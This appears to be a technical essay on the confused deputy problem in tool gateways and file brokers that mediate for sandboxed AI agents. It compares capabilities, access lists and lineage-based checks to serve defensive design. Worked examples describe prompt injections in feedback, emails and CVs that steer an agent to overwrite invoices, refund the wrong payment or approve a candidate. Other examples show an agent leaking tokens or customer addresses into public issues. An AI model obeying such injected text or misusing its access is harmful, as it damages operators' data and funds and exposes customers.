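# The confused deputy problem in mediators that act for an AI agent

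## The compiler that overwrote a billing file, and the mediator with the same fault

The confused deputy problem is an access control fault in a deputy, a program that acts for a requester while also holding authority from another source. The fault occurs when a request leads the deputy to use that other authority for something the requester had no right to bring about. Authority here means the effects a program can cause, directly or through other programs. The problem takes its name from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records after a user supplied the name of the billing file.

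AI agents can introduce the same fault. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes its environment, reasons about what to do next and executes a tool call, often over many turns.

An operator who does not want a language model to hold passwords or open files can run the agent in a sandbox and place a mediator outside it. A mediator is ordinary software that performs the agent's requests with access the agent lacks. A tool gateway, for instance, receives the agent's tool calls and forwards them to the services behind it. In the *Bounded Agents* (2026) design, every tool call passes through such a gateway, and an action the gateway refuses never reaches the backend, whatever text the model writes. The gateway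 is therefore a natural place for a check. But it also has a great deal of authority and takes requests from a program with almost none, and Hardy's compiler was in much the same position.

### The compiler in SYSX

Hardy calls his account "a nearly true story" and says he changed inessential details. It took place about eleven years before he wrote it, at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The company's operating system protected files much as Unix does. The company kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX, and users ran it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT. They could also name a file to receive optional debugging output.

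Tymshare's staff added code to the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the language people used. The code wrote them to a file named (SYSX)STAT, a name fixed inside the compiler. To let the compiler write there, the staff marked it with "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its home directory. The compiler's home directory was SYSX.

SYSX also held (SYSX)BILL, the file with the billing information. The accident then took four steps:

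1. A user who had come to know the name (SYSX)BILL ran the compiler and gave that name as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for output.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had home files licence and that BILL was in its home directory, so it opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing information, and Tymshare lost it.

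Later accounts often simplify the story. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives the compiler write access to BILL itself, so that it can record charges there, and acknowledges the simplification in a footnote. The paper is right that the lesson about deputies is the same, but the original has a detail that is useful to anyone building a mediator. Hardy's compiler had no reason to write to BILL. Its licence covered a whole directory so that it could write to one file, STAT. A licence for STAT alone would have protected BILL, but a user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and ruined the statistics. Hardy reminds his readers that any solution has to protect STAT as well.

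### The repairs Hardy tried

Checking the file name would not have fixed the compiler's fault, because a name does not show whether the user has a right to the file. Refusing every file in another directory would have blocked people who had good reasons to send output there. Refusing only names in SYSX would have blocked anyone with legitimate access to SYSX, who might well want output there. The programmer who wrote the output code could not have included that check anyway, because the name SYSX did not exist yet. Refusing only BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and somebody would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

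Hardy also points out that the output code was correct when written. It became wrong when Tymshare added the licence, though nobody had changed the code. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right change was not obvious.

Changing the operating system's rules did not solve the problem either. Each new clause that let programs open some category of file created security holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for when a program could open a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

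Tymshare eventually added a system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler select which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could open the debugging file with the user's authority alone, so a request for BILL would fail. This fixed the immediate problem, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had permissions other than file access. Hardy found no obvious way to generalize the call, and the changes it required spread through the system.

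He leaves it as an exercise for the reader to show that one more repair, access lists, does not solve the problem. An access list records who may use a file. *ACLs Don't* (2009) argues that access lists cannot give correct decisions when more than two parties interact, because the information needed for a correct decision is lost from one message to the next. In the compiler case, the user sends a message to the compiler, which then sends one to the operating system. The access list on BILL might well allow the compiler and exclude the user, but the operating system receives its message from the compiler, and nothing in that message shows that the user chose the file name.

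### Two sources of authority

In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler ran with authority from two sources. It had the permissions of the user who ran it, and the licence also let it write in SYSX. It needed the licence to write the statistics and the user's permissions to write the debugging output. It "had no way of expressing these intents", because a request to open a file contained only a name and didn't specify which permission to apply.

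Two terms make the diagnosis more exact. Designation means saying which object a request is about, for example by a path name, a web address or an account number. The string (SYSX)BILL designates a file, and anyone who knows it can type it. Ambient authority is permission that applies automatically because of a program's identity, without the program specifying which permission it means to use. Miller and colleagues define it as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Their example is the Unix call that opens a file: the calling program presents no credential, and the call succeeds or fails depending on the permissions the program already has.

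In Hardy's case, the user named the file, Tymshare's staff gave the compiler the authority to write to it, and the request to open the file combined the two for the first time. Miller and colleagues argue that combining designation and authority in this way is likely to produce confused deputies. Requiring a specific key for each request, instead of automatically checking all the compiler's permissions, helps because the compiler could keep one key for its own files and use another for the user's. This helps only if the compiler chooses the key before making the request. If it tries every key until one works, it can still use its own authority on a file the user named.

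Hardy's remedy removes the separation by using capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both designates an object and carries the permission to use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file and uses it to write statistics. The user passes the compiler another capability for the debugging output's destination, and the compiler uses that one to write the output. The user doesn't pass a file name, and the operating system has no separate permission check to perform.

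Purdue University's lecture slides *Analyzing DAC* show the result as three numbered slots. The compiler has a capability for STAT in slot 1 and one for BILL in slot 2, and slot 3 holds whatever capability the user passes in for output. The code that writes output always uses slot 3. A user who has no capability for BILL can't pass one in, so the compiler won't write that user's output to BILL, even though it has its own capability for BILL in slot 2.

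The holder of a capability can also derive a weaker one from it to pass on, but never a stronger one. This is called attenuation. For example, someone who can write to a whole folder could let an agent write to only one file in it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adopts attenuation as a basic building block for agent systems.

A programmer can still build a confusable deputy out of capabilities. In the mailing-list thread *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved this impossible. William Leslie replied with a counterexample in which a deputy puts its own capabilities in a map and lets the client choose one. The client's choice then only designates a capability, and the authority behind it is the deputy's.

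### A formal condition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, states the fault in four clauses. Write (o, r) for the privilege of performing operation o on resource r, and Priv(p) for the set of privileges that a party p has. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it;
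3. U sends D a request;
4. as a consequence of the request, D executes (o, r).

All four clauses hold when U is the user, D is the compiler and the privilege is (write, BILL). They also hold for (write, STAT). The user may not write STAT, the compiler may, the user runs the compiler, and the compiler writes its statistics as a result. This is the compiler's intended behavior, so the four clauses are too broad as they stand.

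Gallo narrows them with the idea of authority to cause. Each request starts with a set of privileges, C₀, that covers everything the requester is entitled to cause, including effects it could not produce directly. Someone who pays through a payment gateway has no direct access to the banking system but is entitled to cause the payment, so the gateway is carrying out a legitimate delegation. C₀ does not constrain the compiler's statistics, which are its own housekeeping. That leaves the fault itself, in which the request designates a target r, (o, r) is not in C₀, and the deputy executes (o, r) because of the request.

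From here Gallo proves that the fault is impossible in any system where each step of an execution continues the previous step and carries no more authority than it did. If Cᵢ is the authority at step i, then Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ at every step, so a privilege missing from C₀ cannot appear later. The proof is short because the model counts any authority from elsewhere as belonging to a different execution. It is harder to decide which execution an action belongs to, and Gallo concedes that a manipulated program could present an action caused by a request as its own housekeeping. To exclude such effects, Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, adds the requirements of complete mediation, which means that every effect is checked, and causal attribution, which means that the system can tell which request led to which effect. The paper also grants that capabilities already handle the classical case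 of a single call.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk give a different definition in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They fix a set of memory locations that an adversary would like to overwrite. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every such location, either the location ends up with the same value whatever code the adversary runs, or the adversary could have written the final value there without the deputy. Their simplified compiler, which writes its output to whatever location the caller names, meets neither condition, because different source programs leave different contents in the protected location and the caller cannot write to it directly.

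This definition covers more cases than Gallo's. In one example, the deputy copies a value from a location the adversary can modify to one it cannot. The adversary controls only the content, not the destination, and Rajani and colleagues compare this to an attack on a protected database through a web server. In another, a true-or-false value from the adversary determines whether the deputy writes 41 or 42. Capabilities stop the attack in which the adversary supplies the target, but not these, because the deputy already holds the capability it needs. Karp would presumably not count these as confused deputy attacks, since for him a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else".

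The wider definition has its own drawback, because some influence is intended. A user who submits a longer program may properly get a larger bill. Rajani and colleagues therefore let the programmer mark a piece of the deputy's code as endorsed, which excludes it from their test. Both definitions thus depend on a human decision, about what a requester may cause under the narrower one and about which influence is acceptable under the wider one. The narrower definition is the more practical starting point for a mediator, because it concerns the arguments a request uses to pick out an object, and a builder can find those in the interface. The wider one also covers the harm that a request's content can do even after the mediator has fixed its destination.

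### The same fault in an agent's gateway

Suppose a company runs an agent that reads customer feedback and writes a weekly report. The agent runs in a sandbox with no disk access, and its only network connection is to a gateway. The gateway offers a tool named write_report, which takes a path and some text. The gateway runs under a service account that can write anywhere in /company, because reports go to several departments and the gateway keeps its own log there. The company's invoices are in /company/finance/invoices.csv.

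One week, a feedback message includes an instruction to send reports to /company/finance/invoices.csv from now on. The agent calls write_report with that path. The gateway opens the file, which the operating system allows because the service account has write permission there, and the report replaces the invoices.

| Tymshare | The agent system |
|---|---|
| The user who ran the compiler | The agent, as requester |
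| The compiler | The gateway, as deputy |
| Home files licence for SYSX | The service account's write access to /company |
| STAT, the compiler's own file | The gateway's log |
| The file name for debugging output | The path argument of write_report |
| BILL | invoices.csv |

Hardy's observation about the licence also applies to mediators. An operator who gives the service account access to one more folder changes what every existing tool can do, without editing any of them. A gateway rule that rejects paths under /company/finance has the same weakness as a check for BILL, because it doesn't protect a payroll folder that someone creates elsewhere next month.

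Gallo's refinement is necessary here. The agent has no direct access to any file, so on a literal reading of the four clauses, every successful call to write_report would be a confused deputy attack. The gateway needs a statement of what the agent may cause it to do, for instance create new files in /company/reports and nothing else. If nobody has written one, the gateway can check the call only against its own permissions, which allow the write to the invoices.

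Hardy's user chose the name BILL, whereas the agent took its path from a stranger's message. The message was a prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it in order to change what the model does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may obey. Current language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data because they receive both as one sequence of text, from which they predict the next token.

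Outside text can contain instructions without being an attack. A user who asks an agent to follow a recipe wants it to act on "bake at 350°F". Siu and colleagues therefore speak of indirect prompt injection only when the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The gateway cannot judge that from a path and a block of text. It does not need to, because the formal condition does not depend on motive, and the write to the invoices would be the same fault if the model had made up the path.

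Much of the recent literature treats the agent as the deputy. Siu and colleagues describe an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries, which the agent provides using its own access to the personnel database. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar view and lists three differences from the operating-system case: the program that decides is probabilistic and depends on its prompt, the authority is spread over people, operators, agents and services, and the hostile request arrives inside a document or an email. In its worked example, a user asks for a summary of invoices in an inbox. An email in the inbox contains a request for payment, and the first agent passes this request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction. A tool then receives a valid credential and carries out the write. The service at the end of the chain can authenticate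 its caller, but it cannot detect that an email caused the call.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where the agent is the requester. An agent that lacks a permission sends a request to a second agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. The report-writing example has the same arrangement, with a mediator in place of the second agent.

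Both readings can be true of one incident, since injected text can mislead the agent and the agent's request can then mislead the gateway. We concentrate on the gateway because it can be fixed reliably. David C argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed, while a language model is "inherently confusable" and leaves a risk that designers can only reduce. He recommends safeguards that do not rely on a model. A mediator is ordinary code, so its developer can specify which authority applies to each request. If the gateway wrote reports only with authority that the agent was entitled to use, the call naming invoices.csv would fail even if the message had completely misled the agent.

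### Stolen secrets and misused access

In a confused deputy attack, the deputy keeps its credentials. Hardy's user never obtained the compiler's licence, and the agent never saw the service account's password. A thief, by contrast, obtains a key and uses it without the deputy's help. Changing the key shuts out the thief, but a gateway with a new password will still overwrite the invoices. Tokens that work only with a particular cryptographic key don't prevent this either. Gallo notes that such binding restricts who may present a token, but that the legitimate holder can still apply it to an unrelated request. In a confused deputy attack, the deputy is the legitimate holder. Keeping secrets from an agent is therefore worthwhile, but it does not by itself protect anything the agent can reach by sending requests to the deputy.

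An agent can also misuse access that it properly has. Suppose the company allows the agent to replace any file in /company/reports, and an injected instruction makes it overwrite last quarter's report with nonsense. The privilege is the agent's own, so the first clause of the condition isn't met and there is no confused deputy. Siu and colleagues discuss this kind of misuse under action alignment, the requirement that each action serve the user's task. Their example is a cooking assistant that turns on a microphone to record the room when the user only wanted recipe suggestions.

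A gateway that compares the request with the agent's entitlement will allow the overwrite, because the agent is entitled to make it. Preventing it requires either a narrower entitlement, such as permission to create new reports but not replace old ones, or a judgement about whether the action fits the task. David C cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, an agent that has just read a stranger's feedback would have very little access of its own to misuse, but it also couldn't file the report until something other than the agent supplied the authority to write it.

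## Deciding whose authority a mediator uses for each request

A designer can begin by listing the mediator's operations and recording, for each one, what the agent supplies, which permission the mediator uses, who granted it, and whether the agent could have produced the effect alone. For example, a shop's tool gateway might have three operations: read a project file, open an issue (a bug report or request) on a code-hosting site, and refund a payment. The agent runs in a sandbox with no disk, no keys and no network connection except to the gateway.

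| Operation | What the agent supplies | Permission the gateway uses | Who granted it | Could the agent do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | A path | A service account that can read everything in /projects | The system administrator | No |
| Open an issue | A repository, a title and some text | A token that can open issues in every company repository | The head of engineering | No |
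| Refund a payment | A payment number and an amount | A key that can refund any payment | The finance department | No |

An operation that only sorted a list the agent sent would have "yes" in the last column, and no one would gain anything by sending it a misleading request. Each "no" marks an operation for which the gateway supplies the authority and the agent's arguments determine what that authority is used on.

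The column on who granted the permission shows the designer whom to ask about its purpose. Finance issued the refund key so support staff could repay customers, and may never have considered an agent that reads customers' emails.

The list still doesn't state what the agent is entitled to cause, which Gallo's condition requires. That depends on the task. Suppose Maya, a support engineer, asks the agent to find out why the shop charged a customer twice and to return the money. A reasonable grant for this run would let the agent read files in /projects/checkout, open issues in the checkout repository, and refund up to $40 of payment 8841.

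Some entries are easy to miss. The repository argument also determines who can read the issue, so opening an issue in a public repository publishes whatever the agent writes in it. If the gateway fills in a missing repository from the most recent issue, the agent can choose the repository by opening an issue there first. The gateway's own log also needs an entry, because the gateway writes to it with a permission that no agent request should use.

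### Three designs and three wrong requests

A gateway can check a request against a policy and then use its own standing authority. It can instead act as the requester, either by taking on the requester's identity or by doing only what both are permitted to do. Or it can act only with a capability that the requester presents.

Now suppose a prompt injection, or an ordinary mistake, leads the agent to name the wrong object in every call. It asks to read the payroll file, open an issue in the public docs repository, and refund payment 8814, which belongs to another customer. The gateway's policy lets support agents read anything in /projects, open issues in company repositories, and refund up to $40 at a time. Maya cannot read payroll files, but she can open issues anywhere and refund any payment through the shop's support system.

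| Wrong request | Standing authority after a policy check | Acting as Maya | Acting with presented capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read /projects/payroll/salaries.csv | Succeeds | Fails | The agent has no capability to present |
| Open an issue in docs | Succeeds | Succeeds | The agent has no capability to present |
| Refund payment 8814 | Succeeds | Succeeds | The agent has no capability to present |

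Standing authority failed here because the policy was loose. This design can be safe, since a rule that compared the payment number with the one in Maya's support ticket would have stopped the refund of 8814. Its weakness is that the payment processor accepts the gateway's key whether or not the check ran. If a programmer adds a fourth operation and forgets its rule, the operation still passes every ordinary test and runs with all the key's permissions. The rule must also examine the same object that the gateway then acts on, which is harder than it sounds when a request identifies the object by a path name.

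Alan Karp objects to two familiar remedies of this kind in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing-list thread that Mark Miller opened in 2026. To validate a request's input, the deputy must know what the requester may do, and Karp points out that this knowledge can itself violate a policy or a law, such as the US health privacy law HIPAA. This matters most for a gateway that serves several organizations, and much less for the shop, which already knows what Maya may do. Karp also says that least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs, has nothing to do with confused deputies. This is true of the fault itself, since Hardy's compiler could have ruined its statistics file even if its licence had covered only that file. But least privilege can limit the loss, because a confused gateway loses less money if its key can refund only $40 at a time.

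When the gateway acts as Maya, it doesn't need a payroll rule to block the payroll request. It tries to open the file under her account, and the operating system refuses. The other two requests still succeed because Maya is allowed to do far more than this run should be. Karp identifies this kind of impersonation as the real problem in many cloud services, where it is the only way to delegate.

Miller and colleagues explain why systems built on access lists end up with such broad identities. An access list names its subjects, and someone has to keep those names up to date, so designers prefer a small, stable set of user accounts to a new subject for each process. In 2003 they knew of no access-list implementation that treated each process as a separate subject. Short-lived identities for programs have since become common, and an operator could create one for each agent run. But someone would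 still have to add it to the list for every file, repository and payment that the run may touch.

Intersecting rights is stricter than impersonation. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, the authority of an agent is whatever the capability sets along its chain of delegation have in common, counting only capabilities that have not expired. If M is the set of things Maya may do, R the grant for this run and G what the gateway may do, then the gateway performs operation o on resource r only if

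(o, r) ∈ M ∩ R ∩ G.

All three wrong requests fail because none of them is in R. Java and Microsoft's .NET did something similar inside a single process. Before a sensitive operation, the runtime walked back through the calls that had led to it and required every caller to have the permission.

An intersection can also forbid too much. The gateway is allowed to write to its log but the run is not, so the log entry fails unless the designer exempts it. Maya has rights in the support system but none at the payment processor, so a literal intersection at the processor would block every refund. The sets therefore have to describe what each party is allowed to cause, and a policy has to translate "refund payment 8841" into the processor's terms. Gallo writes this step as Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ T(Cᵢ), where Cᵢ is the authority at one step and T is the policy that translates it for the next service. The guarantee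 depends on T. If T turns "refund payment 8841" into "use the refund key", the restriction is lost, and Gallo classes that as a policy error outside the model.

Requests that need two people's rights pose a different problem. Suppose Maya can read a log in /projects/checkout, a supplier can write to the supplier's own repository, and they ask the agent to copy the log there. The intersection of their rights allows neither the read nor the write. The union would let the supplier pick any file Maya can read and have it copied. The gateway needs to match the correct person's rights to each argument, using Maya's for the source file and the supplier's for the destination.

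A capability supplies that. In the third design, the program Maya uses to launch the agent creates three capabilities at the start of the run. The refund capability refers to a small piece of code that holds the processor's key and can refund only payment 8841. The refund operation takes this capability and an amount, but no payment number.

Language models write text, so the software around the model can keep the real capabilities in a numbered table and let the model write "refund 1". If the table belongs to this run alone, a wrong number can only select another of the run's own grants. If Maya's task involves two refunds, the agent can still mix them up.

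In this design, the launcher decides what to grant. If it offers the agent a service that returns a refund capability for any payment number, the agent can request one for payment 8814, and the launcher becomes the confused deputy. To prevent this, Maya has to select the payment herself, or a rule has to take it from the support ticket. The design is also less convenient, because an agent that discovers a third mistaken charge halfway through the run must stop and ask for another capability.

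### Are access lists and capabilities two records of the same facts?

Miller and colleagues reject the idea that access lists and capabilities differ only in how they record permissions, which they call the Equivalence Myth. The two seem to contain the same information because both can be read from an access matrix, a table of all permissions with a row for each subject and a column for each resource. An access list is one column of the table, and a list of capabilities is one row.

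Their reply is that the table omits how subjects refer to resources and how the entries change. An access list sits with the resource and refers to subjects, so a subject needs some separate way to name the resource, such as a path. A capability sits with the subject and refers to the resource, so it can serve as the name. Two of the seven properties they define follow from this difference:

- *No designation without authority*: naming a resource always conveys the permission to use it. No access-list system can have this property.
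- *No ambient authority*: a subject must select the permission it uses for each access.

The first property implies the second, because every request has to name its resource, and naming it also supplies the permission. The second doesn't imply the first. Suppose the gateway selects a token for refunds but reads the payment number from a separate field. It has chosen which permission to use, but the number could have come from anyone. Miller and colleagues judge that avoiding confused deputies is hopeless under ambient authority and easiest when names and permissions can't be separated.

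The word "capability" on a product does not guarantee either property. POSIX capabilities, for example, are a fixed set of flags that grant broad powers, such as changing the owner of any file on the system. A process automatically uses the flags it holds, so a mediator that relies on them still has ambient authority.

Rajani and colleagues confirmed the difference formally by giving one small programming language two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks each write against a policy. Under the capability rules, it stops a program from ever obtaining a reference that the program may not write to. They proved that access control allows every step the capability rules allow, but that the reverse is false. A program that stores a forbidden reference without writing to it runs under access control and halts under capabilities. Both sets of rules stop a program from writing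 where it has no right to. The difference matters when one program passes references to another that has greater rights, as constantly happens with a mediator.

Tyler Close made a stronger claim in *ACLs Don't*, that access lists cannot decide correctly once more than two parties are involved, and said that two well-known attacks on websites exploit this error. Close, in *Web-key*, works through one of them, cross-site request forgery:

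1. A web-mail service lets users forward their mail by submitting a form to a fixed address.
2. An attacker builds a page with an identical form, already filled in with the attacker's email address.
3. A user who is logged in to the service opens the attacker's page, which submits the form.
4. The browser attaches the user's login cookie, as it does to every request to that service.
5. The service receives exactly what it would receive in a genuine request, and starts forwarding the user's mail to the attacker.

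The browser is the deputy here, as an agent is when a stranger's text has misled it. Close's diagnosis also applies to mediators. Authenticating a client shows who sent a request, but not which of its permissions the client meant to use. Websites usually defend against this by putting a random secret in the genuine form and rejecting any submission without it. The attacker's page can't read the secret, so it can't produce a valid form.

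The other attack is clickjacking. An attacker lays an invisible copy of a genuine page over a game, so that a click meant for the game lands on, for example, a button that starts a webcam. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* argues for the same repair, which is to put an unguessable secret in the genuine page's address so that the attacker can't load the page.

The shop could attach Maya's identity to every message, so that the payment processor receives both her identity and the gateway's. That goes beyond a simple access list, which considers only the immediate sender, so it doesn't refute Close's claim. It also wouldn't be enough. The web-mail service correctly identified its user but had no sign of who had chosen the forwarding address. Similarly, Maya's identity would show the processor who started the run, but not that 8841 came from her and 8814 from a customer's email.

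The arguments so far are about models. In a web-standards debate with Miller and Close, Stachowiak (2009) objected that the literature on capabilities mostly covers whether they have technical flaws and whether they can do what access lists can do, which does not settle how to design secure systems. The objection is fair against any general claim that capabilities are superior, since Miller and colleagues compare properties and report no count of faults in programs written either way. The case for using capabilities in a mediator is narrower and stronger, because the first property rules out the fault a builder wants to exclude there, which is a requester naming an object it has no right to.

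### Revocation, confinement and leaked tokens

Miller and colleagues argue that one can withdraw the access a capability gives, though they grant the standard objection that nobody can literally take the capability itself back. In the shop's case, the launcher would create two linked objects and give the agent only the first. The first passes each message to the second, and the second passes it to the refund code. To end the access, the launcher tells the second object to drop its link to the refund code. The agent and anyone it passed the capability to still hold it, but they can no longer use it to reach the refund code. D. D. Redell described this method in 1974.

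According to Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, the supposed proofs that capability systems cannot revoke access assume that a system controls access only by rearranging its graph of who can reach what. That assumption leaves out forwarders, which control access through what a program does. Some systems have an even simpler method. Heiser notes in *Object Capabilities* (2025) that revocation is easy where the operating system's kernel keeps each process's list of capabilities. A gateway that keeps the table of grants for each run is in a similar position. None of these methods can undo a refund that the agent has already made.

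The second objection is that capabilities spread without limit because a holder can pass them to anyone. But in the systems Miller and colleagues defend, a holder can pass a capability only to a party it can already reach. If the launcher gives the agent no route to a stranger, the agent can't pass the stranger a capability.

W. E. Boebert made the influential argument against this in 1984. It involves two levels of secrecy, with Alice at the low level and Bob at the high level. Bob may read low files but must not write to them, because he could leak secrets that way. Alice stores her capability for writing to a low file inside that file. Bob reads the file, obtains the capability and uses it to leak secrets. Miller and colleagues accept that this attack works if a program can store a capability anywhere it can store data, but they reject that premise. Nearly all capability systems keep capabilities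 and data separate, so Bob never receives the capability if his right to read the file covers only data. They also cite a formal verification that systems with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce the confinement Boebert thought impossible.

Their reply does not protect an agent that holds its capabilities as text. If a refund token is in the model's context, the model can write it into an issue, where every reader can copy it. This is Boebert's attack, with the issue as the low file. The numbered table restores the separation, because publishing the words "refund 1" does not reveal the token. Even without the token, anyone who can send the agent instructions may still get it to use its capability for them.

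Capabilities sent as text can also leak. Close proposes web addresses that each contain a random 64-bit string and give whoever has the address one particular permission. If a service has issued a million such addresses and handles a thousand requests a second, an attacker who used all of its capacity would need 292 years for an even chance of guessing one. Accidental disclosure is much more likely. When a user clicks a link, the browser normally sends the new site the address of the page the user came from, in the Referer header. A link in a private email could thus reveal the email's own address to a stranger, so Close put the secret in a part of the address that the header leaves out. In an agent system, secrets can also end up in prompts, transcripts and debugging logs.

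A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Do capabilities work?* says that in practice users keep demanding access lists, and describes a hybrid. The server requires a capability for Alice's photo and also checks that the person presenting it is on Alice's list. If a judge later asks who could have seen the photo, it is easier to answer "only Bob" than "anyone with the capability". This hybrid need not bring back the confused deputy, provided that the identity check can only refuse requests and never supplies a permission that the capability lacks. However, the server has to maintain the list, and Alice can no longer share the photo just by passing on the capability.

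### How a mediator with capabilities can still be confused

The gateway can undo the protection by choosing a capability on the agent's behalf. William Leslie's counterexample is a deputy that keeps its own capabilities in a map and lets the client pick one. Such a deputy is easy to build by accident. For example, a programmer might replace each run's table with one shared table so that the gateway can reuse connections to the processor. The agent would then send "refund 8814" instead of "refund 1", and could select a capability that Maya never granted.

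A capability can also be too broad. Close (2009) quotes a draft web request standard's warning against permissions such as "apply delete permission to any identifier in this request". The holder must present this permission explicitly, as the theory requires, but an attacker who can slip an identifier into the request still chooses what the service deletes. The draft recommends "apply delete permission to resource foo" instead. In the same exchange, Jonas Sicking expected programmers to send their requests through a shared library that adds the security token automatically. Close agreed that poor application design could undo the protection in this way. The library would turn explicit tokens back into ambient authority, and a mediator that attaches a token to every request it forwards could do the same.

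Rights amplification is a subtler route to a confused deputy. Some capability systems let a program combine two capabilities to get authority that neither gives alone, as a can and a can opener together give access to the food. Suppose the agent has a capability to read the record of payment 8841, and the gateway has an "opener" that turns any payment record into full control of the payment. The agent presents its read-only capability and asks for a refund. The gateway uses its opener on the record and issues the refund. The agent identified the payment with a valid capability, but the authority to refund it came from the gateway. Any gateway that accepts an opaque ticket from the agent and looks up the real account behind it amplifies rights in the same way. This is safe only if the lookup returns no more authority than the ticket grants.

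In the remaining cases, the adversary influences only what the deputy writes, not where. Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities alone can prevent these attacks too, but under a severe condition. Except in code the programmer has endorsed, the deputy may not start with any reference, in its code or in the memory it reads, to a target the adversary cannot write to. They say this condition makes their language useless for almost all practical purposes. The shop's gateway could not meet it, because the gateway needs its log and some way to reach the payment processor.

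Their alternative labels each value according to the least trusted source that contributed to it, and blocks a write if the label is too low for the destination. The full version also tracks indirect influence, in which a value only determines which code runs, and prevents every attack their definition covers. A version with lower overhead ignores indirect influence, so it needs some restrictions on programs.

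Labels would be hard to use with an agent. Anything a model writes may depend on any text in its context, so a single customer email would lower the label on every argument the agent sends. The gateway would then block all refunds except those that a person or trusted code had endorsed.

### Tying a permission to the request that caused its use

Gallo's *Proof-of-Continuity* identifies a gap in mediators that hold authority for several requests: they can use one request's authority while serving another. Suppose Maya's agent run may refund payment 8841 and her colleague Tom's run may refund payment 8850. One worker process in the gateway serves both runs and holds both capabilities. Because of a bug, or a request written to exploit one, the worker uses Tom's capability while serving Maya's agent. The payment processor issues the refund because the capability is valid and the worker is its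 proper holder.

In the paper's notation, an event is a triple (o, r, ℓ), where ℓ is the lineage, the chain of steps that caused the operation. A policy A based on possession alone reads only the operation and the resource, so for any two lineages

A(o, r, ℓ) = A(o, r, ℓ′).

Such a policy cannot approve the refund of 8850 when Tom's agent caused it and reject the same refund when Maya's agent did. Gallo concludes that a system cannot rule out confused deputies if its decisions ignore lineage and its deputies hold authority from outside the request. Forbidding deputies any authority of their own would be impractical because services need permissions for their own work, so the decision must take some account of lineage.

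The theorem follows almost immediately from its definitions, but it is useful in practice for classifying existing fixes. A nonce (a number valid only once), a timestamp or a restriction to one audience helps to the extent that it makes the decision depend on which chain of events led to the request. The secret in the web-mail form helps in the same way.

When a requester includes a capability in a request, the request links the permission to its use, which Gallo counts as continuity over a single step. Problems arise when a program stores the capability and later uses it for something else. Miller and colleagues warned in 2003 that a deputy must keep track of the purpose of each permission, and suggested imagining a label on each one as it arrives. *Proof-of-Continuity* adds the requirement that the link between permission and use be preserved across a whole chain of services.

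The paper assumes unforgeable evidence that each step caused the next, which it calls Proof of Relationship, but leaves the construction of that evidence to other work. It also covers only a single sequence of steps, whereas an agent may split a task among several helpers and then combine their results. A real system would also have to decide whether revocation blocks only later steps or cancels the entire chain, which the paper does not settle.

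A builder can still adopt a modest version in which the gateway records the run's identifier in each capability, keeps capabilities with the request rather than in memory that workers share, and rejects any call in which the identifiers differ. This would stop the worker from using Tom's capability for Maya's agent, but it would not separate Maya's instructions from those in a customer's email that her agent has read, because both lead to calls in the same run.

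### Misuse of what the agent may already do

None of the three designs stops an agent from misusing access it properly has. Maya's agent could refund the full $40 when the duplicate charge was $12. It could read a file of customer addresses in /projects/checkout and copy them into an issue in the checkout repository, where outside contractors would see them. Even a careful policy check would allow these calls, Maya has the right to make them herself, and the agent holds a valid capability for each.

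Tighter grants help with the refund. The gateway could take the amount from the payment record, so the agent would decide only whether to repay the customer. The leak is harder to prevent, because reading the file and opening the issue are both reasonable on their own. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes basing decisions on what happened earlier in the session, so that an agent that has read confidential material may no longer send anything outside. That rule would keep the addresses from reaching the contractors, but it would also block a legitimate bug report from an agent that had needed the same file to find the bug.

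## Opening files for an agent by path name

A file broker is a mediator that opens files for a sandboxed agent. In the simplest design, the agent sends a path as text and the broker opens the file with its own, wider rights, much as Hardy's compiler did.

Suppose an operator lets an agent use everything in /data/work and nothing else. The broker runs under a service account that can read and write all of /data, including /data/work-private and /data/payroll. The agent's own commands run in a sandbox that shares /data/work, so they can create files and links there. For each request, the broker takes four steps:

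1. It receives a path, such as /data/work/june/report.txt.
2. It normalizes the path, which means making it absolute and removing segments such as `..`.
3. It compares the result with /data/work.
4. It asks the operating system to open the file.

The first three steps handle only text. In the fourth, the kernel, the core of the operating system, looks for an actual file by following the path one component at a time. The broker fails whenever the kernel ends up somewhere other than where the text indicated.

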